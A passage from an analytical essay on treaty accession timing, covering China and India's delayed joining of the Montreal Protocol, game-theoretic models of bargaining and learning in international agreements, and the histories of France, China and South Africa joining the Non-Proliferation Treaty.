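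UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) lists China's accession to both the Protocol and the London amendment on 14 June 1991, and India's accession to both on 19 June 1992. When China joined, the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to a British parliamentary answer in Hansard (1991).

China's last year of delay was apparently procedural. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records its delegate saying that the government had spent the time setting up technical bodies and completing the legal formalities. India's last two years look more deliberate. In October 1991 a British minister said the government understood that India would join once enough states had ratified the London amendment to bring it into force (Hansard, 1991). The amendment needed twenty ratifications. According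 to UNEP's table, the twentieth came on 12 May 1992, and India acceded 38 days later. India had won its concession in 1990 but waited to join until the promise was certain to bind the countries that would pay.

Other things also changed in the same period. The Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and Pfluger counts the threat of sanctions among the reasons both countries joined. In Fearon's terms, this threat raised the cost of holding out. China also wanted its exporters to stay competitive, and its environment agency stood to gain money and authority from the fund. India had fewer domestic supporters of joining, since two-thirds of its users of the restricted chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government could barely locate.

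The chairman of the scientific panels also told the parties in November 1992 that eliminating these chemicals had become much less expensive than experts estimated in 1989, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). Only states that joined late knew this when they joined. But because it was good news, by Bernanke's principle it gave states no reason to wait.

Winning better terms did not always bring states the money they expected. By June 1991 the fund had received $12.7 million, although donors had pledged $53.3 million for that year. India had expected about $2 billion for its phase-out but had received just over $10 million when India Environment Portal published *The phase continues*. China did better, since the fund covered most of China's switching costs, according to Pfluger.

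### Where the model fits badly

The ozone parties could make their concession by amending the treaty. The NPT's text is fixed, so x and y can't be two versions of it, and the treaty couldn't be changed to meet India's demands for a different nuclear bargain. A holdout from a fixed treaty can still bargain over related matters, such as a security guarantee, the terms of nuclear trade or the details of inspection. Fearon's model applies only if another government controls one of these and wants the holdout to join badly enough to trade it for accession.

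Another difficulty is that nobody in the model cooperates until the bargaining ends, whereas a treaty open to all can operate without the holdout. If China had stayed out, it would still have benefited from the ozone that other countries saved. In the first row of the table, the worse deal is worth 0.3 per period to the state that accepts it. A state that gets more than 0.3 from other countries' restraint while staying outside will never accept that deal, however long the others wait. Members then have to offer more or make staying out less attractive, as the ozone parties did with trade restrictions and nuclear suppliers did with export rules.

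Having many parties can also weaken a holdout if the others don't need it, because they may settle without it. Fearon notes that this risk works like a higher discount rate, which shortens the stand-off. The NPT came into force without France, China or India, and most small states had even less power to delay it.

The restriction to two deals also matters, because standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement when states can compromise between the two and know each other's costs. The ozone parties could have chosen almost any figure for the fund, but governments can't divide nuclear-weapon status under the NPT in the same way.

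### Paying late joiners may teach others to wait

If members pay a holdout to join, other states may conclude that they should have held out too. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a state, and it thinks members may pay 30 next year to anyone still outside. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that payment is worth 27 today. The state gives up 10 by waiting a year, so it should wait if it puts the chance of payment above 37%.

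The United States was worried about setting a precedent before the London meeting. In a statement of 15 June 1990 (George Bush Presidential Library, 1990), the White House backed a fund only in a "nonprecedential framework". It justified the exception by saying scientists understood the problem, the remedy would work and the cost was predictable. The parties wrote a similar reservation into UNEP's *Decision II/8*, under which the fund is without prejudice to arrangements on other environmental issues.

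Such reservations about precedent offer weak protection. Within a year Malaysia's delegate called the fund precedent-setting and a possible model, and in 1992 Denmark's environment minister wanted the Protocol to set the trend for climate change and biodiversity. Pfluger thinks that taking part in the negotiations gave China more leverage in later environmental talks.

The design of the fund was a better safeguard. It paid developing members according to the cost of complying, regardless of when they joined. Mexico, which had accepted the Protocol in March 1988, was as eligible as China. Early members, including Mexico, Egypt, Brazil and four other developing parties, also got seats on the first committee that ran the fund, while the holdouts did not. In the example above, a state that could expect the 30 whether it joined now or next year would have no reason to wait.

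This doesn't remove the incentive to delay for a state so important that members will create the payment only because it hasn't joined. China and India may well have been in that position. Smaller developing countries could leave the bargaining to them and still receive the same benefits. Seventeen countries joined between June 1990 and June 1991, so the fund's immediate effect was to bring states in. It is harder to establish whether the fund encouraged delay in later negotiations.

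### Telling a bargainer from a learner

A state waiting for information and a state holding out for terms should respond differently to events.

| Event or evidence | State waiting for information | State holding out for terms |
|---|---|---|
| Others offer money, but no new facts arrive | Little change | Moves towards joining |
| New facts arrive, but no new offer | Joins or decides against | Keeps its demand, perhaps at a new price |
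| Other states come to need it more | Little change | Asks for more |
| The offer has a firm deadline | Decides on its best guess | Settles at the last moment |
| Similar states join without an answer | May wait anyway | Waits only if it has more leverage |

Fearon notes that governments in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US negotiators' authority expired. A treaty that stays open for accession indefinitely has no such deadline, so a researcher has to look for deadlines elsewhere, such as an expiring aid offer or a new export rule.

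On most of these tests, China and India were bargaining over the Protocol. They publicly demanded something that other governments could provide, and promised to recommend joining as soon as those governments did so. There is also some evidence that they were learning. Shortly before the London meeting, they told a UNEP working group that they were still estimating what a phase-out would cost. But Brazil and Egypt were doing the same studies, and both had joined the Protocol by the time of the meeting, so countries could evidently join without knowing the cost. A study also helped a country that was about to ask for its full costs work out how much to request.

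## The case for joining before the facts are known

A single decision-maker never loses by learning more, because it can ignore what it learns. That is why the state in the earlier worked example could gain by waiting a year. But a treaty needs several states, and if they all act on the same news, they can all expect to do worse than if none of them had learned anything.

Suppose two states are considering a treaty that takes effect only if both join. One would gain 8 and the other would lose 2. Neither knows which it will be, and the odds are even. Each therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, and both join. If they find out before they decide, the state that would lose refuses, and the two states miss a joint gain of 6.

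Waiting is worth nothing, because whenever one state turns out to be the winner, the other is the loser and stays out. A government that thinks only about its own choice will overlook this. It will reason that waiting lets it join only when it turns out to be the winner, which raises its expected gain from 3 to 0.5 × 8 = 4.

The winner can still save the treaty by paying the loser at least 2, and can afford up to 8. A payment of 5 leaves each state with 3, the amount each expected before it knew whether it would win or lose.

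### Who gains, and how large the danger is

Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, traces the idea to the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued in 1985 that people agree more easily on fair rules for a society when they don't know where they will end up in it. They called this ignorance a "veil of uncertainty". The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties. But the economist Richard Cooper, who studied treaties against infectious disease, concluded that governments cooperate only once they have largely settled what works.

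Young and Cooper could both be right, because Young wrote about governments that don't know who will gain, and Cooper about governments that don't know whether cooperation will do any good. Suppose the two states in the example gain or lose together, with an even chance that under the treaty each will gain 8 or lose 2. Joining before they know which is still worth 3 to each. But if they learn first, neither will refuse a treaty that the other wants, so they join whenever the treaty helps and only then, and each expects 4.

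Most treaties involve some of each kind of uncertainty. Let s be the chance that the two states end up on opposite sides. Joining before they know has a joint value of 6 whatever s is. If the states can't pay each other, learning first has a joint value of 8(1 − s), so they should join early if s is above 1/4. If they can pay each other at no cost, learning first has a joint value of 8 − 2s, which is never less than 6, so joining early is never better.

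### Three countries that don't know their shares

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled the first kind of uncertainty for three countries that share a pollution problem. Each country decides whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. Cuts cost every country the same, but some countries benefit more than others. The countries know the total benefit but not their own shares. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

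*The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) uses a version with simple numbers. A one-unit emissions cut anywhere is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. Before the countries know which value is theirs, each expects a unit to be worth 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 6²/2 = 18. A country that left would also expect 18, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins, so all three stay in.

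The table shows what each country gets once it knows its share.

| Value of a unit of cuts | All three join | It leaves and the other two stay | Nobody joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 54 | 51 | 29 |

Now the country that benefits least leaves, because it gets 10.5 outside and nothing inside. The other two can't sustain a treaty either, because the middle country would get 9.5 in it, less than the 10 it gets if nobody joins. Learning therefore cuts the total gain from 54 to 29.

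Na and Shin found that, in general, all three countries join if they negotiate before they know their shares, and at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. They concluded that better scientific information may do harm and that countries should negotiate early, while they still look alike.

The result holds only if the countries cannot pay each other. In the table, the country that benefits most is 13.5 better off inside a full treaty than outside it, and the one that benefits least needs 10.5 to stay. Any payment between those amounts from the first country to the second would keep all three in the treaty.

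Kolstad and Ulph (2008) point out in *Learning and international environmental agreements* that no more than three countries ever join in a model of this type, so Na and Shin got full membership only because their model had three countries. In Finus and Pintassilgo's version with ten countries, three join if they decide before learning their shares, and two join if they decide afterwards. Learning still does harm, but to a treaty that most countries would not have joined anyway.

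### Countries that don't know the size of the danger

Kolstad and Ulph made the stronger claim that learning can do harm even when all countries face the same danger. In their model, each country either pollutes or stops. Polluting is worth 1 to the country that does it and causes damage g to every country, itself included. Because g is less than 1, no country stops on its own. A group of n members stops only if n × g is at least 1.

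The only stable treaty has just enough members for them to choose not to pollute. If one leaves, the rest start polluting again, so nobody leaves. In a larger treaty, a member could leave and the others would still choose not to pollute.

Suppose there are ten countries, and g is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. Total welfare is 0 if all ten stop and averages −25 if none does.

| When countries learn g | Members if g is 0.2 | Members if g is 0.5 | Expected total welfare |
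|---|---|---|---|
| After all decisions (no learning) | 3 | 3 | −17.5 |
| Before joining (full learning) | 5 | 2 | −18.5 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to stop (partial learning) | 2 | 2 | −21 |

Full learning, in which countries find out how severe the damage is before deciding whether to join, raises average membership from 3 to 3.5 but lowers welfare, because the treaty has fewer members when the danger is greater. Partial learning, in which they find out after joining but before setting emissions, gives the worst result. A member of a five-country treaty knows that if the damage proves high, the other four will stop polluting even if it leaves. It therefore has less to lose by leaving, and only a two-country treaty is stable.

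Kolstad and Ulph found this ranking in nearly all cases. The exception is when low damage is likely enough for a second, larger treaty to be stable under partial learning, and that treaty does better than both alternatives. *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2011) allows damage to differ independently between countries. With that change, partial learning looked even worse, but full learning looked less harmful under some conditions.

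The 2008 model gives a weaker argument for joining early than Na and Shin's. It depends little on countries not knowing whether they will win or lose, since no country in the model learns that it is a loser. Learning does harm because fewer countries join the treaty when they learn that the danger is greater, a result that follows from the assumption that each country can only pollute fully or stop.

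The ranking also depends on governments being indifferent to risk. In *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion*, Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2014) dropped that assumption and found that learning could help moderately risk-averse governments. Above a certain level of risk aversion, learning did harm, because a government that doesn't know the facts may fear the worst enough to stop polluting on its own. They later switched to a different standard measure of risk aversion and ran 500,000 simulations. With risk-neutral governments, no learning was best in about 87% of cases and full learning in about 11%. With the most risk-averse governments, the figures were about 2% and 92%. Governments facing a possible catastrophe are unlikely to be risk-neutral, so these findings make Kolstad and Ulph's result much less persuasive.

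### The reply that payments can remove the harm

The journal version of Finus and Pintassilgo's paper (2013) argues that learning does harm only in exceptional conditions. In their model, countries choose how much to cut, so each cuts more when it learns that the danger is greater. If only the size of the benefits is unknown, three countries join whatever they learn, and knowing the truth helps them choose the right cuts. The 2009 version gives the results for each kind of uncertainty.

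| What countries don't know | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefits | Learning helps | Learning helps |
| Who gets which share | Learning does harm | Full learning is best with ten or more countries |
| Both | Full learning is worst with fewer than 29 countries and best with 32 or more | Full learning is best with five or more countries |

Payments compensate losers and also let members divide cuts more efficiently. Countries with different benefits would make very different cuts if each acted alone. Because each extra unit costs more than the last, members can achieve the same total more cheaply by sharing it evenly. Only members enjoy that saving, which gives them a reason to stay in. Fujita, an economist at Kyushu University, extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that with side payments it makes no significant difference whether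 they negotiate before or after learning. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) also reached much more positive conclusions about learning, using a climate model that allowed payments and had realistic differences between regions.

These results assume that payments cost nothing to arrange and that countries keep their promises to pay. Donors have been slow to pay into the ozone fund, which suggests these assumptions are optimistic. Countries would also have to agree on the size of the payment. In the two-state example, any amount between 2 and 8 would save the treaty, which leaves the states 6 to bargain over and could lead to the kind of stand-off Fearon described.

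States can avoid that fight by agreeing on the payment before they know who will pay it. If both promise in advance that the winner will pay the loser 5, each is certain to end up with 3. So even if governments wait for the facts before setting limits, they have good reason to agree early on how to compensate the losers.

### What the models leave out for weapons

All these models describe pollution. They assume that countries are equally well informed, that members comply, and that each country cares only about its own costs and benefits. None of these assumptions is reliable for a treaty that limits weapons.

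Military secrecy means one state may already know who will win. In the two-state example, such a state signs only if it is the winner, so its partner should treat willingness to sign as a warning. If the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side already knows, its own risk of losing rises from one-half to two-thirds, and its expected gain falls from 3 to about 1.3. If it puts that chance above 75%, it should refuse to sign. Early agreement therefore requires that states not know who will win and that they believe their rivals don't know either.

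Rivalry makes payments harder to arrange. Suppose each state counts every unit its rival gains as half a unit lost to itself. Before they know who will win, the treaty is still worth 1.5 to each, so both join. Once they know, the loser needs a payment of at least 4 to join, instead of 2, and the winner will pay at most 6, instead of 8. The case for joining early is therefore stronger between moderate rivals than the pollution models suggest, because the two are less likely to agree on a payment later. If each counts a rival's gain as an equal loss, the treaty is worth nothing to either, even before they know who will win.

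A weapons treaty can also affect outsiders differently from a pollution treaty. A country outside a pollution treaty still enjoys the cleaner air, which tempts members to leave. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?*, Finus and Pintassilgo note that large agreements form much more easily when they make outsiders worse off. An arms treaty may do that if members refuse to trade with outsiders, but it may instead give an outsider a military advantage over members that have disarmed.

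States are more likely to cheat on a treaty if they join before they know their shares. A state that joins afterwards expects to gain, but one that joined early may find that it loses from the treaty and so has a reason to cheat or leave. A treaty joined early therefore needs stricter inspection and a penalty large enough to deter states from leaving. In the two-state example, the loser stays only if that penalty is more than 2.

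This conflicts with the earlier finding that a state can join more safely if it can leave easily. That is true for a single state, but if every state can leave easily, the treaty may last only until the state that loses from it finds out that it does. *International environmental agreements with a stock pollutant, uncertainty and learning* reports a related result from a two-period climate model. If countries commit for both periods, the prospect of learning does no harm unless expected damage and uncertainty are both high. If they can choose again each period whether to be members, learning raises later membership but lowers total welfare.

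Finally, this argument applies only if states don't yet know how a treaty will affect them. Because the NPT had a cut-off date, every government knew whether it would join as a nuclear or non-nuclear state, though early parties couldn't be sure how far inspections would reach or which of them would later want a bomb. Governments might face more uncertainty in an AI agreement if they made it before they knew which country would lead.

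## Why France and China joined only in 1992

France and China could join the NPT as nuclear-weapon states at any time, so waiting put neither their status nor their arsenals at risk. Staying out didn't help their weapons programmes either, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all kept testing and building warheads as members. Any benefit France and China got from staying out for more than twenty years must have come from other sources, such as exports, political independence or new information.

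### France promises to act like a member

On 12 June 1968 Armand Bérard, France's representative at the United Nations, told the General Assembly that France would not join the treaty but would behave as its parties did. *Adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires* (Cabanel 1992), the French Senate's report on the accession bill, explains that France thought the urgent task was to get rid of nuclear weapons, and objected that the treaty instead endorsed the monopoly of the states that had them and so discriminated against everyone else. The objection was odd, since France was one of those states. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* gives a more self-interested reason, which is that French leaders saw the treaty as an infringement of their independence and thought France's survival depended on a separate nuclear force. But the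 treaty did not limit that force, so this reason accounts for their dislike of the treaty better than for what they hoped to gain by refusing to join.

France took several years to turn its promise into rules. In May 1975 the prime minister set up a small interministerial group to examine exports of large nuclear plants and sensitive equipment. Planned sales to South Africa and Pakistan then attracted attention abroad, and in September 1976 the government created a council of ministers under the president to control nuclear exports. A month later, the council declared that France would not help nuclear weapons spread. Exporters received detailed instructions in April 1977.

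The United States wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, but France rejected this rule. According to Cabanel, French officials feared that strict conditions would push developing countries to trade with each other or with China, or to build their own uninspected enrichment and reprocessing plants. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing argued in 1977 that economic need would defeat any blanket ban. The argument has some force, though it also served France's commercial interest in selling reactors.

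France didn't need to stay outside the treaty to sell on these terms. Many members read Article III just as loosely, and Cabanel notes that by 1975 the United States had delivered more than half of its exported nuclear power stations to countries outside the treaty. As a member, France could probably have kept most of its customers.

### The announcement of June 1991

France first sent an observer to the treaty's review conference in August 1990. On 3 June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced that France would join, as part of a worldwide plan to control nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. Five days earlier President George Bush had proposed a plan for the Middle East alone, which French officials thought too narrow and too favourable to Israel. France would have found it awkward to propose worldwide controls while refusing the main nuclear treaty. According to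 the Los Angeles Times, Claire Tréan wrote in *Le Monde* that the decision put no new constraint on France, but that the government hoped it would make French statements on disarmament more credible.

The French government described its decision to join as a logical next step. In a written answer to a member of parliament, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*, it cited its recent work on non-proliferation with other governments, beginning with a declaration that European leaders adopted in June 1990.

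Cabanel, the senator who wrote the report, judged accession "essentially political" and expected it to have fairly limited effects, because France already applied the treaty's principles. He thought the treaty contained no real penalties, so a member could secretly acquire what it needed for a bomb and then withdraw, risking little more than disapproval. He still recommended joining, because he thought the system worked better the more states belonged to it. When the Senate's foreign affairs committee approved the bill on 15 April 1992, its members discussed sanctions, nuclear testing and a Chinese reactor in Algeria, but the minutes contain no mention of anything France had been waiting to learn before joining.

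France did change one policy. At the G7 summit in London in July 1991, it agreed to require full-scope safeguards, and it announced the rule on 24 September, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. French firms could no longer sign new contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria or Cuba. Existing contracts could continue, and the government could still approve exceptions for safety equipment at existing plants.

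The effect on nuclear testing was less direct. On 8 April 1992 Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told parliament that Mitterrand had suspended French tests in the Pacific. *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026), by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), lists accession, the end of the Cold War and domestic politics among the circumstances that led the government to reconsider testing. Cabanel insisted that the treaty did not require the suspension. The treaty mentions an end to testing only in its preamble, by referring to a 1963 treaty that France had never joined.

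But Cabanel also expected testing to dominate the 1995 conference on extending the NPT, because Mexico and other non-aligned countries had said they would agree to an extension only if there was a complete test ban. He regretted that France had suspended its tests so early, since it might have traded the suspension for something there. If joining weakened France's weapons program at all, it did so through this kind of political pressure rather than a legal duty.

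### China's exports and its change of policy

Before it had the bomb, China openly favoured proliferation. In 1963 its government argued that the more socialist countries had nuclear weapons, the safer world peace would be. In June 1968, the day after the General Assembly endorsed the NPT, the *People's Daily* called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Chinese officials held that the superpowers' arsenals drove other states to seek the bomb, so the superpowers had to disarm first. In practice, China had become more cautious after its first test in 1964. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs, and China reportedly refused requests from Egypt and Libya.

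In the 1980s, however, China used its freedom as a non-member, and Chinese firms sold nuclear material to several countries without inspection. South Africa, which had a weapons programme, bought enriched uranium and 60 tonnes of heavy water, a liquid that allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India bought at least 130 tonnes of heavy water, and Argentina and Brazil bought enriched uranium. Most of these sales were for profit, because China's nuclear industry was losing its state funding and needed foreign currency.

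China helped Pakistan in order to give India a nuclear-armed rival. In a secret 1983 assessment, the US State Department concluded that China had assisted Pakistan's weapons programme, and later US evidence indicates that China supplied a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* judges that some of China's activities in that decade would have been clear violations if it had been a party to the treaty. Staying out therefore gave China a strategic benefit that no member could have obtained lawfully, whereas France gained nothing comparable from its delay.

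China also began to accept some of the treaty's rules without joining. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 1 January 1984 and promised to require inspection of its nuclear exports. The United States encouraged this by offering an agreement on nuclear trade, which China wanted because it was short of electricity and hoped to learn from American reactors. According to *In the Nuclear Field*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, an agreement on IAEA inspections in China took effect in 1989, and China joined a convention on protecting nuclear material the same year. But it still wouldn't join the NPT. Joining would have meant breaking openly with Mao's policy and weakening China's claim to speak for the developing world, at a time when Deng Xiaoping needed support for controversial economic reforms.

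In about 1987, Chinese officials began to debate joining the treaty. They saw that China had already promised most of what it required, so joining would require little change. The United States and the Soviet Union had also started to cut their arsenals, which weakened China's main objection, and many developing countries had joined. Some Chinese analysts thought the treaty would help to keep Japan and Taiwan from building bombs. China's nuclear industry wanted American technology, and the United States made membership a condition of supplying it. In spring 1990 Zou Yunhua, an arms control specialist in the Chinese army, wrote that the treaty had defects but had helped to restrain states close to having a bomb. That August, China sent observers to the review conference to see how it worked and whether the treaty was likely to last.

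By then China had another reason to join. It wanted to restore its standing after Western governments isolated it over the army's killing of pro-democracy demonstrators in June 1989. In spring 1991 the discovery that China was building an uninspected reactor in Algeria hurt its standing further, and Joseph Biden, then a senator, called for tying China's normal trade terms with the United States to its conduct on proliferation. Reginald Bartholomew, the State Department's top arms control negotiator, visited Beijing in June, two weeks after the French announcement. Chinese officials told him they were "seriously considering" signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Sign Pact Curbing A-Arms Spread, U.S. Official Says*.

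Premier Li Peng announced China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrialised democracy to visit since the Tiananmen killings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. Japan provided most of China's development aid and had suspended much of it in 1989, so Li had good reason to want the visit to succeed.

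The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991) records that Li privately told Kaifu China was already carrying out the treaty in effect, which was an overstatement given the Algerian reactor. Li also asked Japan to urge other nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but added that this was not a condition. China announced its decision before getting an answer, so it was probably not holding out for better terms.

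China's legislators approved accession on 29 December 1991 (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers*, 1991), and China joined in March 1992. In *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the treaty the "cornerstone" of the non-proliferation regime.

### Did either government learn something that changed its mind?

The most obvious possible explanation is Iraq. Inspectors had completed seven missions in Iraq by April 1992. Cabanel reports that they found more advanced equipment than US intelligence had expected, including a nearly finished factory for making uranium centrifuges, and that Iraq may have been only 12 to 18 months from a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War began. In *La politique étrangère de François Mitterrand*, de Montbrial (2018) presents the French decision as a consequence of the war.

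The timing makes it doubtful that these findings persuaded France. The Security Council issued its order to Iraq on 3 April 1991, and Mitterrand made his announcement only two months later, so much of the detail probably emerged after the announcement. The French government also traced its change of policy to June 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

It is also unclear why this news should have made the treaty more attractive. Iraq was a member and had cheated for years without inspectors noticing. If France had stayed out to see whether the treaty worked, it joined despite discouraging evidence. The war did give governments a reason to strengthen the rules, and France could hardly lead that effort from outside. That gave France a reason to join after the war, but it does not suggest that France had been waiting to learn whether the treaty worked. China's debate began years before the war,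 and its analysts worried more about Japan and Taiwan than about Iraq.

The end of the Cold War is a better explanation, because it affected both countries. It weakened France's case for standing apart from two rival blocs and removed much of China's objection that the superpowers were still arming. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty cutting their long-range nuclear forces on 31 July 1991, ten days before Li's announcement. China had said for decades that the superpowers must disarm first, so this is the closest either country came to waiting for a specific event.

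Even so, the cuts left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, and the NPT was as discriminatory in 1992 as in 1968. In 1983 Mitterrand had set conditions for French participation in nuclear disarmament, including a much smaller gap between the superpowers' arsenals and France's own. Because these were still unmet, he repeated them in the plan that announced France's accession. France still had its objections to the treaty, but they no longer seemed a strong enough reason to stay out.

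Fear of isolation helps to explain China's timing. While both countries were outside the treaty, each made the other look less unusual. France did not tell Beijing before announcing that it would join, and the announcement left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council that still refused. China announced ten weeks later that it would join too. Its officials had been debating membership for more than three years, so the French move probably brought the announcement forward without causing the decision.

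This fear can't explain why France announced its decision to join before China did. France also does not seem to have minded joining last, since it took 14 months to get from announcement to accession, whereas China took seven.

Freedom to export nuclear technology had also become less valuable to France. Cabanel writes that the world nuclear market had been almost frozen since 1975 because of environmental opposition, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and cheaper oil. He quotes the defence analyst Pierre Lellouche, who thought export controls had hardly taken effect because there were so few exports to control. The French rule of September 1991 therefore cost France less in lost sales than it would have in the 1970s. But the slump had begun some fifteen years before France joined, so it can't explain why France joined in 1992.

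China's uninspected nuclear exports had become an obstacle to better relations with the United States and Japan, but they continued after it joined the treaty. In 1995 a Chinese company sold 5,000 specially made centrifuge magnets to Pakistan's uninspected enrichment plant. China promised to stop helping such facilities only in May 1996, under threat of US sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* attributes China's nonproliferation steps since 1992 to pressure from the United States and others. The commercial reward for joining was also slow to arrive. The nuclear trade agreement that China and the United States had signed in 1985 was still dormant four years after China's accession.

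The end of the Cold War probably made joining acceptable to both governments, and each decided to join when doing so was diplomatically useful. France could use the decision in the contest over arms control after the Gulf War, and China could use it to try to escape its isolation.

### Why the option model fits poorly

France and China could join later on the same terms, so they met one condition for a valuable option to delay better than any other state could. They barely met another condition, that joining be hard to undo, because the treaty does not require a nuclear-weapon state to dismantle anything when it joins or to admit inspectors. Leaving would have been embarrassing but would have done them little other harm. In the earlier worked example, a state that could leave with little loss did better to join at once. France in particular had little to lose by joining early and leaving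 if membership turned out badly.

A simpler calculation fits the behaviour of France and China better. If a state would gain prestige worth 3 a year by joining but lose exports worth 5 a year, it stays out. If the value of those exports later falls to 2, it joins. The state would make the same choice each year even if it never expected to learn anything, though its delay may look like patience to outsiders.

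Chinese officials did make some deliberate effort to learn during the debate from 1987 to 1991. They studied how other developing countries had fared and sent observers to a conference before committing. This could explain three or four years of delay out of nearly twenty-four. Before that, Chinese leaders rejected the treaty on principle and, in the 1980s, profited from being outside it.

France and China could postpone joining with little to lose because their status was guaranteed. A non-nuclear state that waited had no such guarantee about its security or its trade, so the two cases are weak evidence about whether waiting benefits a state that must give up a weapons programme to join. They are better evidence about treaty design. When a treaty lets a privileged group keep its weapons and join at any time, its members have no reason to hurry.

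The only deadline that might have hurried France and China was in 1995, when the parties would decide how long the treaty should last. A state that had not joined by then would have had no vote on whether other countries' promises to forgo nuclear weapons became permanent. Cabanel called extending the treaty imperative, and the US Department of State welcomed France's accession partly because it expected French support to help secure the extension.

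## What changed before South Africa and Argentina joined

South Africa and Argentina could join the NPT only as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they had to give up more than France and China did. South Africa had to destroy a small arsenal. Argentina had to let international inspectors into an enrichment plant it had built on its own, and to give up the freedom to build a bomb if Brazil did. If keeping an option open ever benefited late joiners, it should have benefited these two.

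### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had large uranium deposits, and in the 1960s its scientists secretly developed their own way of enriching uranium. Prime Minister John Vorster announced this in July 1970, four months after the treaty came into force, and offered to accept inspection on certain conditions. The pilot plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. By then the government also had a project to develop nuclear explosives, at first for mining and construction. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, says the project officially switched to weapons in about 1977. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of how other governments tried to coerce South Africa, puts the switch in 1974.

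A coup in Portugal in 1974 led its colonies Angola and Mozambique to independence in 1975. South African troops entered the Angolan civil war that October with secret American backing. Congress soon cut off the support, and Cuban troops arrived with Soviet weapons, eventually numbering 50,000. South Africa had no ally to protect it, and its racial policies made it hard even to buy arms.

In April 1978 the South African government approved a three-phase nuclear strategy. First, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States about the bomb. If no help came, it would reveal the bomb publicly or test one underground. P. W. Botha, who became prime minister later that year, expected "the Yanks" to "come running" after a test.

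The strategy never got beyond the first phase. By 1989 South Africa had six complete devices and part of a seventh. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US research group, estimates in *Arsenal and Missile Types* that each had a yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. Stumpf puts the cost of the whole programme at under 680 million rand, or about $200 million.

### Why signing seemed pointless

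Other governments began pressing South Africa to join in the mid-1970s. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, although the reactor was already under inspection, and did not refund South Africa's payment until 1981. In August 1977 the Soviet Union found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa abandoned a planned test there after American threats, and its foreign minister, Pik Botha, offered to discuss joining the treaty. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, South Africa's leaders did not intend to keep the promises they made during the crisis.

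South African officials concluded that the pressure was really about apartheid and would continue whatever they did about the treaty. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." The officials had grounds for their conclusion, since in 1986 an American official told Pik Botha that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

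But the government also valued the uncertainty about its weapons. Pik Botha told President Ronald Reagan in 1981 that signing would end speculation about a South African bomb, and he thought this speculation helped deter enemies. So a promise to lift sanctions might not have been enough to persuade the government to sign.

South Africa got some of the credit for joining the treaty before it joined. In the early 1980s a secret cabinet committee decided to drag out talks with the IAEA on inspections. In September 1987, when the agency was close to suspending South Africa, P. W. Botha said he was ready to negotiate about signing the treaty, and the agency put off its decision.

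### Dismantling first, joining afterwards

In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia, which South Africa controlled, would become independent. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (van Wyk and Möser, 2019) shows from archival records that the South African foreign ministry had drafted a memorandum against relying on nuclear weapons three months earlier. Its officials argued that the weapons had not deterred the country's enemies and had brought it more pressure. They also asked who such weapons could be used against effectively in such a sparsely populated region.

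F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and almost immediately told a few ministers and officials that he would bring in full democracy, dismantle the bombs and join the treaty. He signed the dismantling order on 26 February 1990. Technicians began dismantling the bombs that July and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa acceded to the treaty on 10 July.

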